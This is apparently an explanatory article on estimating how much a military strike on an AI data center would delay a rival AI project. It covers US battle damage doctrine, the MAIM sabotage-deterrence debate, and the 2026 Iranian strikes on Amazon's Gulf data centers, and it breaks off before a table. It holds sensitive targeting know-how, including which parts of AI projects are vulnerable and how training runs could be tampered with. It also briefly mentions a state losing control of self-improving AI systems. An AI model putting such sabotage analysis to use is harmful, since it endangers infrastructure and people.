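# Assessing the damage and setback after a strike on an AI facility

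## What it means to measure a setback

A data center is a building full of computers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. AI companies build and run their models in data centers, which are plausible targets in a war because they are large, fixed and expensive. Iranian missiles and drones hit several commercial data centers in the Gulf in early 2026, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. Under a March 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would threaten to sabotage rivals' AI projects to deter them from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

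A state that destroys a data center can usually confirm from photographs that the building is gone, but it also wants to know the setback, which is how much later the rival will now reach whatever it was working towards. This delay depends only loosely on how much of the building was destroyed. A developer with spare machines elsewhere can lose a whole site and resume work within weeks. Losing a single room can cause a longer delay if it held something that takes most of a year to remake.

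### From the building to the program

After an attack, military analysts estimate what it damaged and how that damage affects the enemy's abilities. They call this battle damage assessment. The US military divides the work into three levels, described in an appendix to *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on targeting.

Analysts first assess physical damage, meaning what the attack broke, burned or flooded at the site. They judge it at particular aimpoints, since a strike meant for one part of a building may not bring down the rest. "No damage" and "destroyed" are easy to identify, but the grades between them are subjective. For buildings, those grades depend on the share of the target area that the attack damaged. Analysts label each finding confirmed, probable or possible to show their confidence in it. They send a first report, often based on a single source,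 within an hour or two of receiving information. They also have to consider whether the enemy has hidden or faked damage.

Functional damage is how much of its ability to do its job the site has lost, and for how long. Analysts mostly infer it from the physical damage and whatever other intelligence they have. They need to know which parts the site cannot work without and how much it produced on a normal day, so somebody must have studied it before the attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also require an estimate of recovery time, which covers both repairing the target and replacing its function by other means. That estimate depends on spare parts and on backups or substitutes, which an engineer could help assess, and on the pace of operations, the expected length of the fighting and the enemy's determination to rebuild.

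System-level damage is the effect on the whole program the site served, including its other sites and reserves. Specialists assess it by combining the functional reports on individual targets and comparing them with what they know of the larger system. According to the manual, intercepted communications and other signals will often be the best evidence here. This makes sense because a picture of one site shows little about arrangements at another.

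The 2018 edition is public, but current joint publications require a military login, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart dated 25 March 2025. The wording may have changed, but officers still learn the three levels. The Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment Course Syllabus* (2026) describes a five-day course with lessons on each level, including half an hour of instruction and a three-hour exercise on the system level.

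Confidence usually falls from one level to the next, partly because each estimate builds on the previous one and adds its own assumptions. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that a strike wrecked a hall of computers, 80 percent sure that if so the site cannot do its job, and 60 percent sure that if both are true no other site can take the job over. The chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 43 percent. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the fidelity of an estimate "diminishes the further one gets from the initial, direct effects," and add that analysts often have relatively little information for the functional judgment. Where no data exists, analysts may enter their pre-strike prediction as a placeholder and refine it as reports arrive. This is sensible, but a guess about the enemy's backups made before the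 attack can remain in the estimate made after it.

More evidence would help with all of this, but it would help less with predicting the enemy's choices. American University's *What Damage Did the US Do to Iran's Nuclear Program?*, an article by a scholar of intelligence, distinguishes puzzles, which enough evidence can solve, from mysteries, which no amount of evidence can. Damage at a bombed site is a puzzle, but the long-term effect is a mystery because it depends on how leaders adapt, which they do not yet know themselves. The same seems true of an AI developer just after a strike. Its managers could open every file to an inspector and still be unable to say when they will finish, because they have not yet decided what to rebuild, rent or drop.

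Confidence tends to fall in this way, but there are exceptions. An intercepted message that work has resumed elsewhere could settle the system-level question even if the state of the original building remained unclear. The first level can also be hard to assess. According to the same American University article, US military leaders and CIA officials argued during the first Gulf War over what airstrikes had done to Iraq's armored forces. In 2025, burial under a mountain hid much of the damage at Iran's Fordo enrichment site.

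### What a frontier AI project consists of

To apply the three levels to AI, an analyst needs to know what the "system" is. A frontier AI project is an effort to build a model at or near the limit of what any developer can do, and most of the terms used to describe it come from how such models are made.

A developer trains an AI model by running a computation on a large body of data. This training run often lasts weeks or months and adjusts billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. It takes place on a cluster, a large group of AI chips that work on one job over a fast network. During the run, the software saves checkpoints so that training can resume after a failure. Each checkpoint contains the weights and the optimizer state, extra numbers that the training procedure needs to continue. Using the finished model to answer requests or do work is called inference.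 A large training run is much harder to spread across many sites than inference, which divides easily because each request is a small, separate job.

The project as a whole then has six parts:

- **Chips.** Mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar specialized processors. They supply most of the project's computing power, or compute.
- **Buildings and power.** The halls, the cooling, and the equipment that brings in electricity.
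- **Model weights and checkpoints.** Files, which a developer can copy like any others.
- **Code and methods.** The training software, and the knowledge of which techniques work. Better methods get the same result from fewer calculations, so developers speak of effective compute: the amount of compute adjusted for the quality of the algorithms.
- **Data.** The text, images, recordings, tasks and test results that the model learns from.
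- **Staff.** The people who know how to put the rest together, some of it never written down.

Only the first two are bulky. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College write for the Modern War Institute that training can use clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, and that a single run could soon need up to a gigawatt of power, enough for a city. One rack of AI equipment can draw over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors. Newer cooling methods require overhauls that may not be practical in many existing buildings. So a developer that loses an AI data center needs either another with the right chips and enough power and cooling, or time to convert an ordinary one. Vogt and Kollars put the power needed to serve a finished model at about half that of a training facility.

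The other four parts are hard to assess because a strike on a building may destroy all, some or none of them. Files can exist in several places at once, and staff may work in another city. US doctrine's basic question about an industrial target is what it produces, and for a data center the answer isn't obvious from outside. Vogt and Kollars describe data centers as nondescript warehouses, and one warehouse might hold a training run, a service for millions of customers, or a bank's records.

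Analysts also have little ready-made guidance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff point them to guides on functional damage to electric power, transport routes, fuel and telecommunications. The Joint Targeting School teaches students to assess damage to buildings, bunkers, power systems, fuel, transport, ground forces and ships, but its published syllabus has no lesson on computing. An analyst trained this way could say a good deal about a wrecked substation beside a data center, but would need a different kind of knowledge to judge how losing the substation affects an AI training run.

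### A difference between two dates

Setback has a simple definition. For a stated goal *g*,

setback(*g*) = date of reaching *g* after the strike − date of reaching *g* without the strike.

If a developer would have finished a model on 1 June and now finishes it on 1 September, the setback is three months. By the same definition, a project that gives up for good has an infinite setback, because it never reaches its goal. If a government responds to the strike by doubling a project's budget, the project might reach a distant goal earlier than it otherwise would have, which would make the setback negative.

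On the day after the strike, the analyst has to forecast both the date the developer will finish the model and the date it would have finished without the strike. The first date may eventually become known, if the developer releases the model or a spy reports that it exists. The second can never be observed, because the strike did happen. A drug trial deals with this problem by giving some patients no drug, but the analyst has no identical project that escaped the strike to use for comparison.

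Analysts can still estimate when the model would have been finished without the strike, using the developer's own schedule, the pace of its earlier models, or the progress of similar companies that were not attacked. But schedules slip, the next model may be harder to build than the last, and no other company is a close match. The training run might also have failed without the strike, or the next shipment of chips might have come late, and analysts would then blame the strike for a delay that would have happened anyway.

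The resulting error can be larger than the setback itself. Suppose the best estimate before the strike was that a model would be ready in June, give or take three months, and it appears in September. If it would have been ready in March without the strike, the attack delayed the developer by six months. If it would have been ready in September anyway, the attack caused no delay. Studying the damage more closely will not narrow that range, because the uncertainty is about when the model would have been ready without the strike. This is one reason to expect disagreement over setbacks to continue after the evidence is collected, as the American University article predicts for the dispute over Iran.

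### The choice of goal

The goal *g* in the definition matters as much as either date, because a developer has many goals at once and one strike delays them by different amounts.

The narrowest measure of a setback is the delay in finishing the current training run. This depends on how recent the last surviving checkpoint is and how soon a suitable cluster becomes available. An analyst who knows both can estimate how many weeks the delay will last.

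A developer whose goal is to match a given model, such as the best one a competitor has released, has more than one way to reach it. It could abandon the interrupted run and start a new one with methods that need less compute, or it could build on a model whose weights another company has published. The setback to this goal could therefore be shorter than the setback to the interrupted run. It could also be longer, if the run was only a first step and the later steps needed the same lost site.

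Keeping a lead is a different goal again, because it also depends on what the other side does in the meantime. Suppose one developer is two months ahead of its rival. A setback of six weeks leaves it about two weeks ahead, and a setback of three months puts it a month behind. If the rival loses four weeks because its own data centers are damaged in retaliation, the six-week setback shortens the lead by only two weeks. A state that strikes to stay ahead should therefore care about the difference between the two sides' setbacks, while one that strikes to stop a dangerous model from existing at all should care about the absolute date by which the model could be built. A claim that an attack "set the program back by six months" doesn't give either state the information it needs unless it also names the goal.

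### Two worked cases

Suppose a developer has two clusters of equal size at different sites. A strike puts the first site out of use for 12 months when a training run there has ten weeks to go. The last checkpoint, saved two days before the strike, survives elsewhere. The developer takes six weeks to get the second cluster ready, then resumes the run there. It repeats the two lost days, completes the remaining ten weeks, and finishes 16 weeks and two days after the strike.

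Without the strike, the run would have finished after ten weeks, so the setback is six weeks and two days. The 12 months describe the delay to the site, and an analyst who reported them as the delay to the run would overstate it by a factor of about eight. US doctrine allows for the correct answer because its definition of recovery time includes replacing a target's function as well as repairing it. However, an analyst would need to know about the second cluster to reach that answer.

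The lost year still delays other work, though. Suppose the second cluster was due to start training the next model in the same week that the interrupted run was moved there. If the developer can find no other chips, the next model can't start training until that run ends, which makes it ten weeks and two days late. This is in addition to the delay of about six weeks to the first model.

The reverse can also happen. A fire after a strike damages the power equipment and destroys one storage room, but the chips still work and the developer has the site running again in a month. The room held eight months of measurements from the company's own laboratory, the only usable copy of the data for a run that was about to begin. If staff start collecting again at once and at the old pace, the run begins eight months late. Someone judging by satellite pictures of the repaired and busy building would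 estimate a setback of one month.

As a rough rule, the setback is the time the project needs to recover whichever requirement takes longest, using the fastest option for each, plus the time the developer spends repeating work. In the first case, the project needed a cluster, and the faster of its two options took six weeks. In the second, it needed both a working site, which took one month, and data, which took eight months.

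The rule assumes that repairs happen in parallel and that no useful work can start until everything is in place. Real projects are more flexible. A developer might continue at half speed with half its chips, so the delay would depend on how much computing the goal requires. Or it might not need the missing part for another three months, in which case the first three months of waiting would not delay it.

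## Three views of what a strike would achieve

Most of the public argument about how long sabotage would delay an AI project goes back to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. Most replies have asked whether states would carry out such threats and whether doing so would start a war. But the proposal also depends on whether sabotage would delay a rival enough to matter. Its supporters think it would. Some critics expect the rival to recover, and others doubt that an attacker could know enough about the project to tell.

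### Sabotage buys time

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers critics of the original paper. Its case for sabotage focuses on interrupting an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. A country that achieved this might leap far ahead of everyone else or lose control of its own systems, and either outcome would give its rivals reason to fear for their survival. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals time to act.

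A short delay would also matter unusually much in that period, as a supporter of MAIM argued in the comments on *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critical essay by Wildeford and Delaney, two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. If AI progress speeds up, a lead of a few months can amount to a large difference in capability. A delay of a few months could then keep two countries roughly level, even if it would have changed little in slower years.

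Hendrycks and Khoja think an attacker could impose a delay of that length because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that a developer can't easily put them underground. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Most labs also have lax security, which helps a well-resourced state find out what they are doing.

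These weaknesses compound each other, because a developer that loses a large site needs new chips, and the state that attacked the site may also be able to hold up the chips. The delay would then depend more on the blockade than on how long it takes to rebuild. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply gives no figure more specific than "months or years", and that describes an interruption to supply, not the developer's overall delay. A developer with chips in stock or a second site would lose less time than that.

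A state that expected an attack could protect its data centers, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying them would take years and a great deal of money. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the effort would make the developer less competitive. The state would therefore lose time either to an attack on exposed sites or to the work of hardening them.

Damage assessment would miss the time lost to hardening, because nothing has been hit. That lost time would also confuse any later estimate of the setback. Suppose a project has already slipped by four months because its managers were moving equipment into a bunker, and a strike then delays it by another two. An analyst who compares the final date with the most recent schedule will find a two-month delay, which is the effect of the strike. An analyst who uses the original schedule will find six months, which is the effect of the whole policy of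 threatening a strike.

The supporters' most important claim is that sabotage can be worthwhile without stopping the project for good. They made it in answer to an objection from RAND, a US policy research organization. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that a state has little reason to halt its program under threat, because halting is about as bad as being attacked. It loses the program either way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even against a rival determined to race whatever the consequences. If other states tie their threats to the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, the rival has a reason to use safer ones. It also has to divert resources from research to protection. And if it carries on through escalating sabotage, everyone else learns what it intends.

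The aim is therefore a temporary delay. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, but they don't mean it to last indefinitely. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold off the most destabilizing kinds of development for some years, until states can move to verifiable arrangements. By that standard, a strike that delays a rival by a year may have succeeded even if the rival eventually finishes, though much depends on how states use that year.

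### The rival recovers

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expresses doubt that sabotage late in a project's development would stop the project. MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published it about a month after the original proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute its arguments to David Abecassis. The essay doesn't reject force on principle. It opens by recalling that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in 2023 that countries in an international moratorium should be willing to bomb a rogue data center.

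Abecassis relies on deterrence theory's distinction between denial and punishment. A state deters by denial when it convinces a rival that an effort will fail, and by punishment when it convinces the rival that the consequences would outweigh the benefits even if the effort succeeded. A threat to disable an AI project is a threat of denial. MIRI argues that such threats may be too weak unless they make failure nearly certain, and that none of the available kinds of attack seems able to do that.

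If someone tampered with a training run, the developer would probably notice, because developers track a model's performance closely during training. They could then go back to the last good version and lose only the work done since. They could still do this if they noticed late, but they would lose more work. For example, if somebody corrupts a run in its third week and the staff discover this in the seventh, every checkpoint from between those points is suspect and the developer has to repeat four weeks of training.

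Malicious software that wrecks hardware has trouble reaching enough of it. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment program. According to MIRI, it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. AI chips come in different types and belong to different organizations, which makes them harder to attack all at once, and operators who spotted an attack could turn the power off. Missiles and drones also have trouble reaching enough of the hardware, and because they are overt, a government might not dare to use them.

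The essay also draws on tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis between governments. In two of them, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the players representing the US and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides kept advancing, but more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which sabotage halted AI development, even when it included physical strikes. He admits the sample is small. The results also depend on what the players and organizers already believe about recovery, so they are weak evidence of how long a real developer would take to recover.

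MIRI therefore concludes that sabotage "only likely delays, not denies." A state that expects superintelligence to bring world dominance would probably not abandon its project just to avoid a delay. To deter it, other states would have to threaten broader punishment, which is more likely to lead to war. The essay recommends acting long before a project is close to succeeding, while states are still manufacturing advanced chips or gathering them into data centers. Abecassis thinks control over hardware could prevent advanced AI if it starts that early.

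Wildeford and Delaney raise a similar doubt by comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear counterattack will almost certainly do terrible damage, and both sides know it. The effect of sabotaging an AI project is less certain, because the owner can rebuild a destroyed data center or move the training to another one, and developers are increasingly able to work without relying on a single site. A sufficiently determined military project might use hardened sites from the start. Wildeford and Delaney treat the success of sabotage as an open question, though, and don't estimate how long rebuilding or moving would take.

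The number of sites matters too. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates the RAND argument that neither the US nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The supporter of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay referred to "few frontier datacenters." Both descriptions may be accurate, because they suit different goals. Interrupting the largest training run might require disabling very few sites, while ending a country's capacity to train any advanced model would require dealing with every site that could take over.

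States could also deliberately make recovery easier. Mazarr's recommendations for the US include dispersing its AI infrastructure and building in redundancy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, so that enemies aren't tempted to attack and attacks don't disrupt US progress. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) If governments follow this advice, the same strike will set developers back less each year, and an estimate of the setback based on how they worked in 2025 will be too high.

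Supporters and critics both expect sabotage to delay a determined project but not to end it. They disagree about how long the delay would be and whether it would justify the risks. A one-year setback might be what Hendrycks and Khoja hope for but still be too short to deter the state that Abecassis has in mind.

### The attacker cannot tell

A state that wants to interrupt a rival's AI development at the right moment has to know how far the rival has got. Missiles in flight are easy to recognize, but Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI development could take place in concealed or scattered facilities. Even if it happened in the open, a foreign government might not be able to tell how dangerous the resulting system was.

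RAND researchers had the same worry. Mazarr writes that intelligence about the other side's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. He quotes a 2025 warning he wrote with Rehman and Mueller about a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," in which each side studies the other with near-paranoid intensity and may easily misread it.

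Jason Ross Arnold gives the fullest account of the problem in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Intelligence services can look for chips, computing power and data centers, but new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter just as much. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and infrastructure than American companies were using for their best models. Senior US policymakers said it surprised them, and they could not have predicted it from a count of DeepSeek's chips alone.

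Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too quick for intelligence services to follow, and that at least a dozen US labs are developing frontier models, some at several sites. Governments also have good reasons to keep secrets and spread false information. He expects mistakes in both directions. The US might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack, or it might overlook a powerful new design and fail to act.

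All these arguments are about observing a project before a strike, so they don't show how well an attacker could measure the result. Some of them matter much less afterwards, because the attacker no longer has to decide when to strike, analysts know which site to watch, and physical damage such as a collapsed roof is easier to see than an improved algorithm.

An attacker who couldn't tell before the strike whether the rival was six months or two years from its goal will have little idea when the rival would have finished without it. The analyst can partly avoid this problem by estimating the interruption directly, for example as the number of weeks needed to move a training run. But this only works if the analyst knows that the site was doing the training and that nothing else was holding up the project.

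If, as Arnold argues, the number of chips a developer has is a poor guide to its progress, the share of them destroyed may also be a poor guide to how long the strike delays the developer. A developer that has lost much of its hardware also has a strong incentive to look for the kind of savings that DeepSeek found.

Deception is harder to correct for after an attack than before one. Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that before an attack, a state would understate its progress to avoid provoking one. Afterward, it might have reason to exaggerate the damage so that nobody strikes again, or to understate it so that the strike looks pointless. The attacker's possible mistakes also change. It may relax while the rival catches up if it overestimates the setback, or attack again unnecessarily if it underestimates it.

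Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps and to reach some fields well before others. If he is right, there may be no single arrival date for a strike to delay. An analyst could still estimate how long a strike would delay a rival in developing a particular ability, such as finding software flaws, but that estimate might not hold for other abilities.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but argue that it would do so in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is a fair defense of their policy, though it doesn't make a setback easier to measure. More relevantly, they hope that states will eventually verify the location of chips and inspect data centers with the help of AI. MIRI sees a circularity here, because states would be using threats to obtain the inspections on which those threats depend.

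For now, rivals may be able to see more of each other's AI projects than the critics fear, though probably not equally. Arnold writes in AI Frontiers that security at Western labs is shockingly lax and that Chinese labs are much harder to infiltrate, though Chinese companies reveal a good deal by publishing their models. If so, China could estimate the setback to an American project more confidently than the US could for a Chinese one. An attacker can't rely on this visibility lasting, because a developer that has just lost a data center to a strike is likely to take security more seriously.

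### A six-month threshold

Oscar Delaney later returned to the subject on his own and gave probabilities. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, uses ASI for artificial superintelligence and assumes for simplicity that the US is ahead and China is the one considering sabotage. He breaks the argument for MAIM into three premises, each of which takes the earlier ones as given:

| Premise | Delaney's probability |
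|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay US AI development by at least six months | about 60% |
| The US backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about 25 percent. This is his estimate for what he calls descriptive MAIM, the prediction that threats or attacks will keep the US from developing superintelligence alone. He doesn't put a number on the separate question of whether anyone should want that outcome.

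The six-month delay is part of the second premise, so the chance that China is alarmed enough and then causes such a delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. The 25 percent figure is lower because it also includes the chance that the US backs down, so it is not the chance that an attack works. Delaney describes it as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months, but by his own definitions that much delay would already have happened before the US chose whether to back down.

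The second premise, put at 60 percent, also requires both that China attacks and that its attacks delay the US by six months, so each must be at least 60 percent likely. If there were a 75 percent chance that an alarmed China would attack, for example, the attacks would need an 80 percent chance of causing that delay. This is a fairly confident estimate for someone who had earlier stressed, with Wildeford, how uncertain the effects of sabotage were.

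Nearly all the reasons Delaney lists against the second premise concern China's willingness to attack. China may fear retaliation, have no clear red line to enforce, or expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models. Strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are also far outside current norms. He discusses the possibility that attacks might fail only when he turns to the third premise, where he notes that the US could carry on in hardened underground sites or by spreading its training across several places. But he says that computing power is currently very centralized and fairly easy to sabotage, and that protecting it would take time in which China could catch up. China might also tamper with American training runs, or claim that it had. This could cause functional damage without physical damage by leaving the US afraid to use its own models for sensitive work.

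He expects that a determined China could sabotage US development "somewhat effectively" without nuclear weapons. His list of possible attacks runs from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes, and he thinks China is much less likely to use the severe ones. The 60 percent figure therefore covers very different events, and an analyst can't use it to predict what any particular strike would do.

Delaney doesn't explain why he chose six months, but in their 2025 essay he and Wildeford put China about six months behind the US. With a lead of that size, a six-month setback would bring the two countries level, as long as China lost no time itself. Delaney also doesn't specify which goal would be delayed. A delay to "US AI development" could refer to the next model, the automation of AI research or superintelligence.

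### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about what survives a strike. Abecassis's argument depends on a good saved copy of the model still existing after the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja put more weight on hardware, which a developer can't copy. Both could be right about a strike that leaves the developer with all its files but no hardware to run them on.

In that case, the delay depends on how quickly the hardware can be replaced. Wildeford and Delaney say developers can rebuild or move, while Hendrycks and Khoja say a powerful state could block chip supplies for months or years. Neither pair estimates how long it would take to replace a particular site, with or without a blockade.

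Even if they agreed on that, they could still disagree about how long a given loss of hardware would delay a developer. A developer that loses half its computing power might finish its most important model almost on schedule by postponing everything else, but it might also turn out to need the experiments it postponed. None of these essays includes a calculation of the delay, and quantitative modeling of strikes on computing power came later.

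The views also differ on how much an outsider can see. Supporters of MAIM argue that outsiders can rely on poor security now and on verification later, but Arnold expects secrecy and deception to increase as the stakes rise.

It is also unclear how far to trust such estimates. Delaney gives probabilities, while the RAND authors doubt that intelligence on a rival's progress would be good enough to act on. Knowing how earlier estimates of setbacks turned out would help in judging between them. The record of attacks on nuclear programs is the obvious place to look, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to US efforts to hold back Iran's program.

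## How long repair and replacement take

Most of the arguments about MAIM date from 2025, when no wartime case showed how long it takes to replace a bombed data center. The best evidence now comes from the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, where Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in March 2026. The Stack, a technology news site, described this as apparently the first physical attack on a large cloud company's data center. By mid-November, Amazon had not announced when normal service would return in either country.

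The owner was Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents computing power and storage to businesses and governments. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press article from the week of the attack, says that AWS groups its data centers into 39 regions around the world. Each region has at least three availability zones, which are physically separate but within 100 kilometers of each other. If one zone fails, the others should be able to take over its work.

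### The strikes and their aftermath

The fullest account of the damage is AWS's online service log (2026). Around 12:30 UTC on 1 March, "objects" struck a data center in the UAE and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power to the building and its generators, and AWS then had to wait for permission to turn it back on. Early on 2 March, a second UAE zone and one in Bahrain also lost power.

The Stack noted that Amazon didn't mention drones until nearly 36 hours after it first reported a problem. Amazon then said that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had struck close to one in Bahrain. It said the strikes had damaged the structures and disrupted the power supply, and that water used to fight the fires had caused more damage in some places. Reports date this announcement to either 2 or 3 March because of the time difference with Seattle, where Amazon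 is based and where it was still the afternoon of 2 March.

Some functions came back before anyone had repaired the buildings. Amazon designed its main file storage service to survive the loss of one zone, and it kept working normally after the first strike. It started to fail when the second UAE zone lost power. By 3 March, customers could again save new files and read them back, partly because engineers had changed the software. Full access to older files still depended on repairing the damaged sites.

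Later that day, Amazon stopped posting public updates on the Gulf and began informing affected customers directly. It next posted publicly on 30 April, reporting that the Bahrain region was unavailable, the UAE region could not reliably run customers' applications, and restoring normal operations would take several months.

Bahrain had lost a second zone in the meantime, though sources differ on when. AWS later dated the loss to April, but Alkira, a networking company that used the region, recorded trouble in a second Bahrain zone in a 24 March update to *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* covers another attack around the beginning of April. On 2 April, the software company Kong told customers that its Middle East service was out indefinitely because Amazon's data centers there had stopped operating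 (*Major outage in Konnect Middle East region*, 2026). These dates are compatible if the zone first had problems in late March and failed for good in April. Amazon has not said publicly which strike caused the loss.

CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) dates an initial attack on the Bahrain data center to 30 April. That date seems doubtful, because it is when Amazon issued its notice about existing damage. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reports that a ceasefire was in effect that day and traces the damage to the strikes in early March.

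The US and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 17 June, but it collapsed in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026). On 21 July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. ICTbusiness reported that Armed Conflict Location and Event Data, a nonprofit conflict monitor, recorded strikes on one site on 18 and 21 July and on another on 24 July. A Bahraini telecoms company runs one of the two sites and hosts Amazon's equipment there.

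Satellite images supported part of the Iranian claim. The Revolutionary Guards released high-resolution pictures showing heavy damage at both sites. Independent pictures from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites also showed damage, but in less detail, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. The images are good evidence that missiles hit both sites but much weaker evidence that they destroyed everything there, because a coarse picture taken from above can't show which machines still work.

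The status of Amazon's services was no help either, because the Bahrain region was already down before July and the new strikes caused no new outage, as BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* pointed out. If Amazon had spent May and June on repairs, customers could not have told whether the missiles undid that work.

On 15 September, Amazon announced that it could not restore resources and data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. In Bahrain, the damage had spread across several zones and exceeded what Amazon's backup arrangements could withstand. Amazon was replacing damaged infrastructure in the other two UAE zones and still trying to recover resources there. It promised another update on the UAE "in the coming months" and one on Bahrain in early 2027. By mid-November, its log had no later entry for either region.

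The headline of a trade press article, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), goes further than Amazon's announcement. Amazon had given up on particular data and resources, but not on operating in either country. For Bahrain, however, it offered only a long-term commitment to its customers.

### How the forecast changed

Amazon's public forecasts for the UAE region became steadily longer:

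| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Forecast for restoring the UAE region |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Multiple hours |
| 2 March | At least a day |
| 3 March | "Prolonged," and still at least a day |
| 30 April | Several months |
| 15 September | No date, and one zone's data lost for good |

Amazon, which owned the buildings and had its own engineers nearby, first expected a delay of hours but still had no completion date 198 days later. The first forecast wasn't necessarily incompetent, because when Amazon made it, the company had lost only one zone and its staff could not yet turn on the power or test the equipment. Its estimate of "at least a day" was also a minimum, and it remained true. But anyone who had used the early figures as a best guess would have been wrong by months.

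Some of the increase may reflect later events. On 3 March, AWS said the third UAE zone was operating normally, but in September it listed that zone as affected. The company did not publicly explain the change, so it is unclear how much of the longer forecast came from finding damage that had been there since March and how much came from new problems.

In the first week, outsiders had the number of damaged facilities, the broad types of damage and a list of affected services. Chan reported that recovery in the UAE was making progress and that the disruption seemed localized and limited. Eight days after the first strike, Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, wrote that banks, payment services and delivery apps had suffered outages. But outsiders could not tell whether the attacks had affected the US military's computing, which Iran claimed was its interest.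 No one reported that customers' data might be permanently lost.

Amazon's customers were sometimes a better source than Amazon. When Amazon's latest notice was still the one from 30 April, the database company MongoDB was already warning in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that it had no way to recover data held only in Bahrain. An analyst who followed such pages could have suspected a permanent loss before Amazon announced one.

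By September, Amazon knew which data it could not save, and most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying whatever data they could still reach. In Bahrain, most had moved before the second zone failed, as Amazon had advised since March. Customers lost data if their only copy was stored where Amazon could not recover it. Some may have had legal reasons for keeping it there. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes companies that had to choose between risking their data in a missile strike and risking fines for storing it abroad.

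The three levels of damage assessment give very different results here. The physical damage was serious at a handful of sites, and the functional damage in Bahrain was total, but Amazon's cloud division as a whole was barely affected. Haranas reports that it took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a record annual rate of $169 billion. An analyst who judged the harm to Amazon by the state of its Bahrain buildings would have greatly exaggerated it, though the buildings were a fair guide to the harm to a customer with no backup.

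### Why an AI developer might recover faster or slower

The Gulf sites were part of a general cloud service. There is no public evidence that any of them housed a frontier training cluster, so the case is not direct evidence of how long an AI developer would need to replace one.

Amazon may also have been slower than it had to be. Iran hit Bahrain again in July, and a company that expects more missiles has good reason not to install new machines. Insurance had also become expensive. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), gives one estimate of $5 million for $100 million of war cover in the Gulf, 19 times the price before the fighting. Amazon could wait because most customers were already working from other regions. A developer that had lost its only large cluster would be in more of a hurry, especially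 if a government were paying for the repairs.

On the other hand, an AI cluster is harder to replace than ordinary cloud servers because of its power and cooling needs and its scarcer chips. Six months without a recovery date therefore doesn't set a minimum or a maximum for an AI project. It seems more useful to estimate how long each part of a rebuild would take and which part would delay the rest.

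### Buildings, power and cooling

If a strike destroys everything, the owner has to build a new data center. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate how long this takes a major operator, from project approval to running chips. Their figures are roughly medians, based on completed and announced projects and on research into each country's grid and regulations:

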